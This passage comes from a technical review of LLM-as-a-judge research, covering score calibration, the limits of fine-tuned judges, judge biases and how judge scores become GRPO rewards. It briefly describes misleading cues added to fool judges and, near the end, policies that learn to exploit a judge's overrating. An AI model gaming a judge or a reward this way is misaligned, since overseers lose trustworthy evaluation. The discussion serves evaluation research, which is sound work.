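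The idea that the untuned model already has the ability goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether language models can tell if their own answers are right. Larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. On open questions, models first wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. Their estimates were better when they were first shown several of their own attempts at the question.

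The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Judging whether a factual answer is right is also a narrower skill than rating an open-ended one.

### Predicting another model's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, looked for the broader skill in a pretrained-only model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model answered a prompt and then gave its own answer five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answer, and the researchers measured the match as

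calibration = (1 − MAE/9)²

where MAE is the average gap over the five scores. On prompts from HelpSteer2, a public set of answers with human ratings, the model reached 0.632 with only a few examples in its prompt. Solving for MAE gives an error of about 1.8 points. The conversion is approximate, because the published figure is an average of squares, and the true average error is at least this large.

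The target scores came from GPT-5.4, not from people. GPT-5.4 was given human-scored answers to the same prompt where available, so its scores indirectly reflect some human judgement, but the experiment never compares the model's scores with human ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely present before any training for it, since 0.632 is well above random guessing. Random digits would miss GPT-5.4's score by 2.5 to 4.5 points on average, depending on the score. A tougher comparison would be a model that always gives the same five scores, but the paper doesn't report one.

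The paper's two printed examples seem to fit this pattern. Asked what type of rifle an AK-47 is, the untrained model wrongly called it a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It gave its answer 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, while GPT-5.4 gave it 2 and 1. Asked why part of the flashcard program Anki kept closing, the model suggested clearing browser cookies and gave itself the same five scores as for the rifle answer. GPT-5.4 gave the Anki answer 2 for both helpfulness and correctness. Across the whole test, the model did worst on answers that GPT-5.4 had scored very high or very low.

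### Training on 160 prompts

The training method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates two phases 15 times. The first is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, each followed by its five scores, and earns

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × calibration

Quality is GPT-5.4's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. An answer without readable scores earns −1.

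The square in the calibration formula discourages safe guesses in the middle of the scale. If a score is equally likely to be 2 or 8, guessing 5 gives 0.44, while guessing 2 gives 0.56 on average. The paper says the square is meant to put more pressure on large errors, but the first point of error lowers the result by 0.21 and the fifth by only 0.11.

In the second phase, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training program takes answers from the first phase and replaces the model's scores with GPT-5.4's. It computes the loss only on the score tokens, so the model reads the answer but doesn't learn to reproduce it. Because middling scores are the most common, the program sorts the examples into 25 groups, one for each combination of the five qualities and five score ranges (0–1, 2–3 and so on), and draws from the groups in turn.

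These are the results on HelpSteer2. The last column is the approximate error in points:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Quality of its answers | Calibration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.644 | 0.632 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only, about 5,000 prompts | 0.662 | 0.675 | 1.6 |
| Full method, 160 prompts | 0.704 | 0.731 | 1.3 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.642 | 0.696 | 1.5 |
| Without balanced sampling | 0.688 | 0.707 | 1.4 |
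| With the loss on all tokens | 0.652 | 0.674 | 1.6 |

Training also made the answers better, which may explain part of the improvement in calibration. A model that habitually gives itself an 8 becomes more accurate once its answers deserve an 8. However, the version without reinforcement learning made about two thirds of the full gain in calibration, even though its answers were no better than before.

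Restricting the loss to score tokens doesn't fully protect the answers, since the same weights produce both the scores and the answers. On the other three benchmarks, that version's answers were worse than the untrained model's, with quality falling from 0.568 to 0.472 in one case.

The best evidence that the trained model had learned to tell its answers apart is that it stayed accurate across the whole range of GPT-5.4's scores, which no fixed set of scores could do. Its calibration also rose against two judges not used in training, from 0.585 to 0.670 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.651 to 0.709 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each result comes from a single training run.

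It is harder to say whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The "160 examples" are 160 prompts. Training ran for up to 15 cycles of 10 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, so GPT-5.4 scored up to 19,200 answers. That is enough to teach the model a good deal about GPT-5.4's standards. Collecting that many judgements is cheap from a model but very expensive from people.

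Qwen3 also came out after HelpSteer2, so its pretraining data could have included HelpSteer2's ratings. Llama-3-8B, also pretrained-only, came out before HelpSteer2 and started lower, at 0.501. It reached 0.749 after training, but its answers improved so much (from 0.457 to 0.671) that the two effects are hard to separate.

A cleaner test is to keep the model's weights fixed and fit a small formula to its outputs. If the formula ranks answers better than the model's own scores do, the information was already in the model. The experiments below that take this approach used instruction-tuned models or judges built for scoring, so they can't show whether the same is true of models that have only been pretrained.

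### Relabelling the scores

The simplest corrections change only the scores a model gives. For each of their 29 tasks, van den Burg and colleagues fitted a linear map from each model's labels to people's. They treated the labels as separate categories, so the map amounts to a lookup table that replaces each of the model's labels with the one people most often gave to the same items.

The table needed at most 100 human labels per task, and on one medical task, one or two examples of each label were enough. A table fitted on the coherence of one set of reasoning texts also worked on three others.

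The reported average rise of 142% in agreement is misleading because most of it comes from two tasks where agreement started very low. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the average rise is 117% but the median is 7%, and agreement fell slightly on four of the 29 tasks.

Even large gains in agreement may involve little judgement. On the fluency of news summaries, agreement rose from under 5% to about 80% for all three models. Such similar results suggest that the table turned nearly every score into the score humans gave most often.

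Isotonic regression is a more restricted kind of relabelling. It maps judge scores to human scores with the best-fitting function that never decreases, so it can merge scores but can't reverse the judge's order. If people give an average of 4.2 to the answers a judge scored 4, and 4.0 to those it scored 5, both groups end up with the same score.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three model judges gave lower scores than an expert panel. Isotonic regression, fitted to about 330 panel evaluations, removed the average gap. It also narrowed the spread of the judges' scores, because it raised them all while the maximum stayed at 5.

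Isotonic regression can make a judge's ranking less accurate by merging different scores. *Who Judges the Judge?* applied it to ten judges, separately on each dataset. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the completeness of one set of summaries, the correction turned many of its 5s into 4s. This created new ties, which lowered its Kendall correlation with human ratings from 0.62 to 0.54.

When the researchers pooled that dataset with two others, the same judge's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.51, even though it had fallen on each dataset alone. Correcting each dataset separately had put the scores on a common scale. For a jury that combined several judges, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on completeness and rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on whether answers were grounded in their sources. Some weak judges ended up giving every answer the same score, which can happen when a judge's scores barely rise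 when people's scores do.

Corrections with only two adjustable numbers avoid merging. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, recommend running each new judge on a fixed set of human-rated conversations and then matching the human mean and standard deviation:

corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (score − judge mean)

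This correction keeps the order of a judge's scores and makes different judges' scores comparable. But, like SFT on the Indian-language health answers, it can add error by spreading a judge's scores as widely as human scores when the two are only weakly correlated.

For probabilities, the equivalent is Platt scaling, σ(as + b), where s is the raw score and a and b are fitted. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found it to be the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, as judges' scores usually do.

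### Using more than the score

Separating answers that the judge scored the same takes some further input. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, use the judge's written justification, which the judge's last layer turns into a vector φ. A linear formula then predicts the human score:

predicted score = θ·φ + w × (judge's score) + c

The researchers fit θ, w and c to human scores, with a penalty on large weights. If θ and c are 0 and w is 1, the formula returns the judge's score unchanged.

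They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an untuned judge, and Prometheus, a tuned one, and compared it with SFT. The training data were 859 human-scored summaries or 2,030 answers from HelpSteer2:

| Judge and data | Squared error: original | Regression | SFT | Rank correlation: original | Regression | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | 3.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
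| Prometheus, summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | 3.62 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Prometheus, HelpSteer2 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Regression gave the lowest squared error every time, and it still beat the original judges with only 86 summaries or 203 answers. On the summaries, though, the ranking got slightly worse.

The published figures show how this can happen. A well-fitted linear prediction has a squared error of (1 − r²) times the variance of the human scores, where r is the correlation between the prediction and those scores. For Prometheus on the summaries, r was 0.32 and the fitted error was about 2.6, so the variance must be about 2.9. Giving every summary the average human score would therefore have cut the error from 6.35 to about 2.9, and the information Prometheus drew from the summaries reduced it by only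 another 0.3.

Comparing pairs of answers gave better evidence of hidden information. In OffsetBias, a synthetic dataset, one answer in each pair is polished but contains a serious error. A formula based on the difference between the justifications for the two answers, fitted to 680 pairs, raised Llama's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%, while SFT reached 72.3%. The justifications must have held clues that were missing from the scores, but the formula may have learned to spot the way this dataset's errors were made. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the answers, the same method with 8,390 pairs was slightly less accurate than Llama's own scores (63.5% against 64.2%), while SFT reached 77.0%.

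Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, get extra information by asking the judge again with a different emphasis. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a one-line summary of a football article a 6 out of 10. Told to give more weight than usual to how much of the article's important content the summary covered, it gave a 5. Told to give that less weight, it gave a 7. Each change becomes an input to a regression on human scores:

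corrected score = original score − Σ βₖ × (change under probe k)

The researchers fitted the weights βₖ to human scores for 1,280 summaries of 80 articles and tested them on 20 other articles, rotating until they had tested all 100. They did the same with stories, and also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of scores instead of text. These are the average rank correlations with people:

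| | Jev, summaries | GPT-5.6 Sol, summaries | Jev, stories | GPT-5.6 Sol, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.459 | 0.462 |
| Corrected with probes | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.546 |
| Criteria scored separately, no human labels | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.587 |

The judges' weights stayed the same, so the better ranking came from information they already contained. For Jev on the summaries, probes about style, such as length and polish, worked as well as probes about quality. The correction may therefore work partly by removing the effect of style on the judge's judgements.

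*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result with a much simpler input, the length of the response. Adding length to the correction improved the ranking, since judges often favour longer answers whatever their quality.

The probes need many extra prompts (40 for each story), and for GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring each criterion separately and averaging the results worked better. That method had the advantage of using the human raters' criteria, which a developer may not know.

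On four other benchmarks, the probes raised Jev's accuracy on pairs by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, which could be chance. One of the smallest gains, from 78.9% to 79.1%, was on JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct answer, and asking it to give accuracy more weight doesn't tell it which answer is correct.

### Scored examples in the prompt

Showing the judge some scored answers has helped little on average. Van den Burg and colleagues put one human-scored example of each label in the prompt. Average agreement rose by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1% for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4% for Llama-3 70B.

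The effect on individual tasks was inconsistent. Claude's agreement on fluency rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, while Mixtral's agreement on the relevance of summaries fell from 31.3% to 1.9%. Relabelling Mixtral's scores afterwards raised this agreement to 42.8%.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used RewardBench 2, where the judge scores four answers and is right only if the best one alone gets the top score. Showing the judge one scored example raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%, depending on the kind of answer it showed. An example from a different type of question helped about as much as one from the same type. This needed no human labels, because GPT-5.4 scored the example itself.

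Averaging eight scores for each answer helped far more, raising accuracy to 81.5% at about five times the cost. Adding a scored example then made almost no difference (81.7%). Much of the gain came from breaking ties, which count as errors here and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. A one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question brought accuracy to 83.6%. With the same criterion and eight scores, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini matched the 81.5% at about a quarter of the cost. These accuracy figures don't measure how much the models inflate their scores.

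### When do the weights have to change?

If a judge already ranks answers well, relabelling is enough to get a trustworthy average or pass rate. About a hundred human labels may be enough for this, preferably with a two-number correction. Relabelling doesn't help someone who only wants to pick the better of two answers.

If the untuned model's scores rank answers poorly, it makes sense to try averaging several scores, scoring each criterion separately or fitting a regression on the model's justifications before turning to fine-tuning. Success should be measured by how well the corrected scores rank answers left out of the fitting, because squared error can fall by more than half while the ranking gets worse.

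The weights have to change when none of the judge's outputs reflect the difference people see, or when a formula can't extract it from them. Nectar looks like such a case, since SFT gained about 13 points there and regression gained none. Soft prompts leave the weights unchanged, but the ones described earlier needed thousands of labels and access to the model's internals. Subasic and colleagues point out that a developer has to fine-tune a judge again whenever the rubric, the subject or the underlying model changes. A score correction needs refitting too, but that takes only new human labels and a short calculation.

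## Where does a fine-tuned judge still fail?

A tuned judge is least reliable on material unlike its training data, such as an unfamiliar format or answers from stronger models. It also learns its labellers' preferences, and its confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. Broader and newer training data helps a good deal with unfamiliar material, but preferences that all the labellers share are harder to remove. No published study seems to have measured whether supervised fine-tuning on human judgements reduces self-preference.

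### Unfamiliar tasks and formats

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tried four tuned judges on one another's test sets. PandaLM started from a pretrained-only model and the others from chat models. Prometheus had learned to score single answers, and the other three to compare pairs. The first three columns show agreement with the reference verdicts, and the last shows correlation with reference scores:

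| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, untuned | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus did very badly when comparing pairs of answers, but much of that was due to the format. When it scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores, its agreement rose to between 45% and 54%. Judges trained on pairs were less affected by moving to a different set of pairs, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

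Prometheus beat GPT-4 in the last column, but GPT-4 supplied both the reference scores for that column and the scores Prometheus was trained on. On the two test sets with human labels, PandaLM's and Auto-J's, no tuned judge matched GPT-4.

Tuning also made some judges worse at following instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format even when the prompt asked them to reason first. Adding graded examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68% to 41%, although it also cut GPT-4's from 76% to 65%. Telling a judge which quality to assess made little difference for factual accuracy and toxicity, but it raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test from 72% to 87%. The paper reports that it made little difference, despite the safety result.

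Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning on a single task turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. They trained the chat model Vicuna and DeBERTa, a classifier a twentieth of its size, on the same judgements. DeBERTa scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's pairs against Vicuna's 82.4%, and the two did equally well on PandaLM's. DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it. A judge can therefore do well on some of these tests without much general language ability. The experiment doesn't show that training on many tasks would have the same effect.

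Later judges with broader training suggest that it doesn't. FLAMe, which Vu and colleagues trained on 102 tasks, matched GPT-4 on RewardBench. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, provide a before-and-after comparison on four benchmarks. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a general set of preference pairs, with a little SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested Selene, a tuned judge built on Llama-3.1-8B. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%:

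| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 62.2% | 30.3% | 57.0% | 50.8% |
| Selene | 80.2% | 24.9% | 60.6% | 58.0% |

The tuned Qwen improved on every benchmark, though some of the gain may come from it being less affected by the order of the answers. Narrow training therefore seems to be the main cause of the losses Huang and colleagues found. But broad training doesn't guarantee good results on a new task. Selene, for example, gained 18 points on RewardBench but lost five on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

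A fine-tuned judge of creative work also matches reference ratings less closely on new tasks. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tuned a judge, AGC-Judge, on answers to many creativity tests. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the reference ratings on new answers to those tests, but 0.83 on three tests left out of training.

### Answers from stronger models

Even if the task stays the same, the answers a judge grades change as developers release better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They had nine models answer each problem 20 times. Four "weak" models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and five "strong" ones were right 42% to 50% of the time.

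The researchers used three models from each group, leaving out any that was also the judge being trained. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets covered the same questions, with 70,000 training pairs each.

Three instruction-tuned models served as judges. GPT-4o wrote several responses for each pair, each with an explanation and a verdict, and the researchers labelled the verdicts using known solutions rather than human judgements. They trained the judges on the responses with correct verdicts (SFT), on contrasts between correct and incorrect ones (DPO), or on both.

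These are the DPO results on strong models' answers to new questions. Again, a judge had to be right in both orders:

| Judge | Untuned | Trained on weak answers | Trained on weak, then strong | Trained on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

An out-of-date judge was still much better than an untuned one, but training on strong answers from the start added another 4.3 to 7.0 points. With SFT alone, training on strong answers added only 0.3 to 2.0 points.

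The paper puts more weight on another comparison, in which judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong answers than on weak ones, by 1.6 to 5.5 points with DPO. But the untuned models also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so these answers were harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are less obvious. Ministral's drop was smaller after tuning than before. The benefit of training on strong answers is therefore better evidence that judges go out of date.

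Continued training added 3.3 points of accuracy for Llama, none for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral, leaving all three about four points behind the judges trained on strong answers from the start. Singh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that continued training removes most of the advantage of starting again with strong answers. Their chart shows how much continued training improved the old judge, but they describe those small gains as the advantage that remained.

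A better training method might close the gap. The continued training went through the strong answers once instead of three times, with a setting that kept the judge closer to its earlier version. Loosening that setting helped Llama slightly but made the other two models worse.

With DPO, new judges trained on strong answers did about as well on older, weak answers as judges trained on weak ones, and at worst lost 2.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, training on strong answers raised scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points across all three recipes, so the problem seems less serious there.

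The most accurate judge, Mistral after DPO on strong answers, was right on 79.1% of new answer pairs for questions from its training data, but on 69.7% of pairs for new questions. The untuned model did equally well on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The tuned judge had probably learned some of the solutions, since it could tell from every training verdict which answer was correct.

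Because every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, the experiment can't measure whether scores became too high or too low. The debate judge that Arnesen and colleagues tuned did become too sceptical when it assessed a different kind of consultant from those in its training data.

### Faults learned from the labels

SFT trains a judge to reproduce the labels in its training data, including their errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but errors that come from habits the labellers share don't.

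Human labels often disagree. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level students compared answers to 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. They disagreed on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the answers. The paper treats this as inconsistency, though some of it may be a difference in taste.

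Tuned judges can nevertheless be more consistent than the models they started from. Feng and colleagues compared six with their instruction-tuned starting models, and five changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places. M-Prometheus-7B, for example, changed its verdict in 52.8% of cases, compared with 81.5% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, got worse, with its rate rising from 68.7% to 75.7%. The researchers blame biased training data, but the 7B version of JudgeLRM improved, so the data can't be the whole explanation. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

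**Severity.** Suppose one rater scores everything a point higher than the others and happens to rate most of the long answers. A judge trained on the raw scores may learn that long answers deserve an extra point. Beaty and colleagues corrected for this kind of difference before training AGC-Judge. Their raters were three language models, with two of them rating each answer. They estimated the quality of each answer and the strictness of each rater together, using

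P(rater r scores answer p above k) = σ(αᵣ(θₚ − βᵣₖ))

Here θₚ is the answer's quality, βᵣₖ is the quality at which rater r has a 50% chance of scoring it above k, and αᵣ measures how sharply the rater separates good answers from bad ones. If θ is 0.5 and α is 1, a rater with a threshold of 0.5 scores the answer above k half the time, and a more lenient rater with a threshold of −0.5 does so 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was the most lenient of the three and Gemini 3 Flash was the strictest.

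The researchers then turned each quality estimate back into a whole-number score, using the thresholds of the rater whose severity was closest to zero. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on 48,299 of these corrected scores. The same method would work for human raters if enough answers have more than one rater. But it only removes differences between raters. If all three overrate the same kind of writing, the model will treat that writing as better.

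AGC-Judge's scores for 718 short stories suggest that this happened. The table shows average creativity ratings from 1 to 5. The GPT judge is an untuned model from an earlier study:

| Author of the stories | Human raters | GPT judge | AGC-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.93 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 2.98 |

Human raters scored GPT-4's stories and people's stories almost the same. AGC-Judge scored GPT-4's stories 0.51 points higher, even though the prompt included each story's source and a warning against favouring text by language models. Adding half a point to all its scores would correct those in the first two rows but inflate those in the third.

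The GPT judge had a larger gap, 0.83 points, but the two judges are different models, so this doesn't show that the severity correction reduced the preference. They ranked the stories about equally well, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.66 with the human ratings. AGC-Judge agreed more closely with the GPT judge (0.80) than with people, as one might expect after training only on ratings from language models.

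**Superficial cues.** Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure how easily judges are misled. They started from pairs of answers that people had compared, and added cues that shouldn't affect the verdict. Most of the cues favour the worse answer. In an illustration from the paper, a false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 comes with a citation to "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy". The main measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is there. The last column gives the overall loss of accuracy, calculated from the published results:

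| Judge | Training to judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 26.9% | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.6% | 14.3 |
| Selene (Llama-3.1-8B) | Tuned | 23.9% | 14.4 |
| JudgeLM 7B | Tuned | 31.6% | 10.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | Tuned | 38.5% | 21.0 |
| Prometheus 7B | Tuned | 42.4% | 20.0 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. But most of the tuned judges are based on older models, so age and size may explain much of the difference. Selene can be compared with Llama, the model it was built on. Selene reversed fewer correct verdicts, but both lost about 14 points of accuracy. Llama also often changed wrong verdicts to right ones, which suggests that many of its reversals were random.

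Supervised fine-tuning on about 1,200 examples with GPT-4o's reasoning barely changed the share of verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B reversed, from 26.9% to 26.4%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 20.7%, or to 10.8% when the training data included worse answers with misleading cues. So a judge can learn to resist a cue, but it learns this better from examples in which the cue appears in the worse answer.

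The judge may also learn to resist cues too strongly. After this training, Qwen was right on 77.4% of pairs with a cue and 72.1% of the same pairs without one. An irrelevant cue shouldn't make judging easier. The judge had probably learned to treat some cues as signs of a bad answer, which would count against good answers that contain a citation or careful formatting. A fairer test would put each cue on the better answer half the time.

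A judge can also favour a model that was trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines three such cases: the judge and the data generator are the same model, one learned from the other's output, or both belong to the same model family. In each case, the "student" model trained on the generated data may have picked up features that the judge scores highly.

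In the experiments, judges favoured their related students across several models and benchmarks. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than those identified earlier. The student may have a different name and developer from the judge, so the pairing doesn't look suspicious.

Many tuned judges learn from another model's verdicts, and that model may also have written the training data for a student model they evaluate. If GPT-4 did both, the judge may reward the student for sounding like GPT-4. Using labels from people avoids this problem, unless those people used a language model to help them. Developers can instead choose a judge with no connection to the student's training data, but only if they know where the data came from.

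### Confidence that rises without better answers

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, but not on judging. The researchers fine-tuned six models and measured confidence in 12 ways, including the average probability that a model gave to the tokens it wrote.

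With each further pass through the training data, average token probability rose for 51% to 68% of the outputs, depending on the model and task. On reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in about 53% of its answers per pass, but only 8% both gained confidence and improved. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because an answer that is already perfect can't improve. In one clear failure, a model first answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After SFT, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

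A fine-tuned judge can still become more confident in an answer because its wording is familiar. This likely happens because supervised fine-tuning makes text resembling the training targets more probable, whether or not it is correct.

In the paper's main result, calibration got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. "Calibration" here means how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, which is closer to discrimination than to probability calibration.

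The even split may also be an artefact. One of the 12 measures is entropy, which is high when the model is unsure. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the change for entropy is almost exactly the opposite of the change for average token probability (−0.64 and +0.63, for example). This would happen if the researchers had treated high entropy as high confidence. Average token probability became a better guide to quality in 13 of the 18. The results therefore show that confidence can rise for the wrong reasons, but not that SFT usually makes confidence a worse guide to quality.

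The probability a judge assigns to its score or verdict is a more informative measure of confidence than the average probability of all its tokens. If the judge writes a justification, most of its tokens are ordinary prose, and their average probability mainly reflects how familiar the wording is. The debate judge's verdict probabilities became better calibrated after tuning. But a judge can still become overconfident if it trains on the same few examples too many times, so its probabilities need checking against human labels that weren't in its training data.

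### Does tuning on human judgements reduce self-preference?

No published study appears to have measured a judge's self-preference before and after supervised fine-tuning on human judgements. The closest results come from other kinds of training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same chat dialogues, which contain no judgements.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared fine-tuning on human data with fine-tuning on model-generated data. Before fine-tuning, the 8B and 70B Llama models had self-preference scores of 0.258 and 0.238 when ranking summaries. Fine-tuning lowered the scores, and human data lowered them most. However, the human data seems to have been text that people wrote, not their judgements of other texts.

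After training on human data, the 8B judge picked each model's summaries almost exactly half the time. The paper describes this as the removal of any systematic preference, but picking at random would give the same result. If some models wrote better summaries than others, a good judge should have picked theirs more often.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a measure that could be adapted for the missing experiment. It takes a judge's preference for a related model's answers, subtracts the human preference for them, and then subtracts the same difference for six control judges:

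self-preference = (judge − humans) − (average control judge − humans)

Most pairs of related models had positive scores. But if all the judges see the same comparisons, the human figure cancels out, and the score is just the judge's preference minus the controls'. A judge that recognizes good answers better than the controls do could then look biased towards a related model that writes good answers.

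Roytburg and colleagues' control avoids this by comparing how often a judge picks its own losing answers with how often it picks other models' losing answers. Researchers could test the effect of tuning by measuring the difference between these two rates before and after SFT on human judgements. People who didn't label the training data would decide which answers lost and by how much, so that researchers could match each of the judge's losing answers with another model's answer that lost by a similar margin.

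The answers must stay the same, because the tuned model might write different ones. Training another copy on the same examples with shuffled labels would show how much of any change comes from learning the format. The experiment would also need thousands of comparisons, because the standard error of a percentage near 50% is about 2.2 points with 500 comparisons, as large as many of the biases in question, and about 0.7 points with 5,000.

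A fine-tuned judge may still overrate its own answers if the training data didn't include any of them, because nothing in the training directly corrects that bias. If the data does include them, and people score them fairly, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) penalizes the judge for overrating them. In either case, SFT probably won't help where the judge makes the same mistake in grading that it made in answering, unless it also teaches the right answer.

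## What happens when the judge's scores are used to train a model?

If a judge scores every answer two points too high, a model trained on its scores usually learns the same thing it would from accurate scores, because common training methods compare answers to the same prompt. If the judge overrates some of these answers more than others, the model learns to write the kind it overrates most, and the judge's scores become less accurate as training goes on.

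### From a score to a reward

In a common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model in training writes several answers to one prompt. Researchers call this model the policy. The judge scores each answer, and the training program converts the scores into advantages. As *FairJudge* (2026) gives the formula, the advantage of answer j is

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ) / σ

where rⱼ is its score, μ is the group's mean score and σ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

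| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The scores in the first two rows train the policy in the same way, so a constant offset does no harm. The compressed scores in the third row work equally well, provided the small differences between them are real. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that adding the same number to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

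When all four scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. The formula gives 0/0 in this case, but training programs add a tiny number to σ, which makes the advantages zero. Compression therefore does harm when it produces ties. *RewardVerse* (2026) reports that the scores of untuned video judges cluster in a high range, which leaves little signal for reinforcement learning.

A one-point difference can be worse for training than a tie. If a judge that nearly always gives an 8 happens to give one of four answers a 9 and the rest an 8, the 9 gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the other three had each scored 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar case in training recommendation systems. An item that only one of 40 people had named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 had named, though the paper calls this a worst case.

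Noise can also reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, which is the gap between its score and the group mean. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats this gap as the true gap plus the answer's scoring error minus the group's average error. If an answer is better than average and the judge's errors are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation equal to the answer's true lead, training in groups of eight would push the answer in the wrong direction about 14% of the time.

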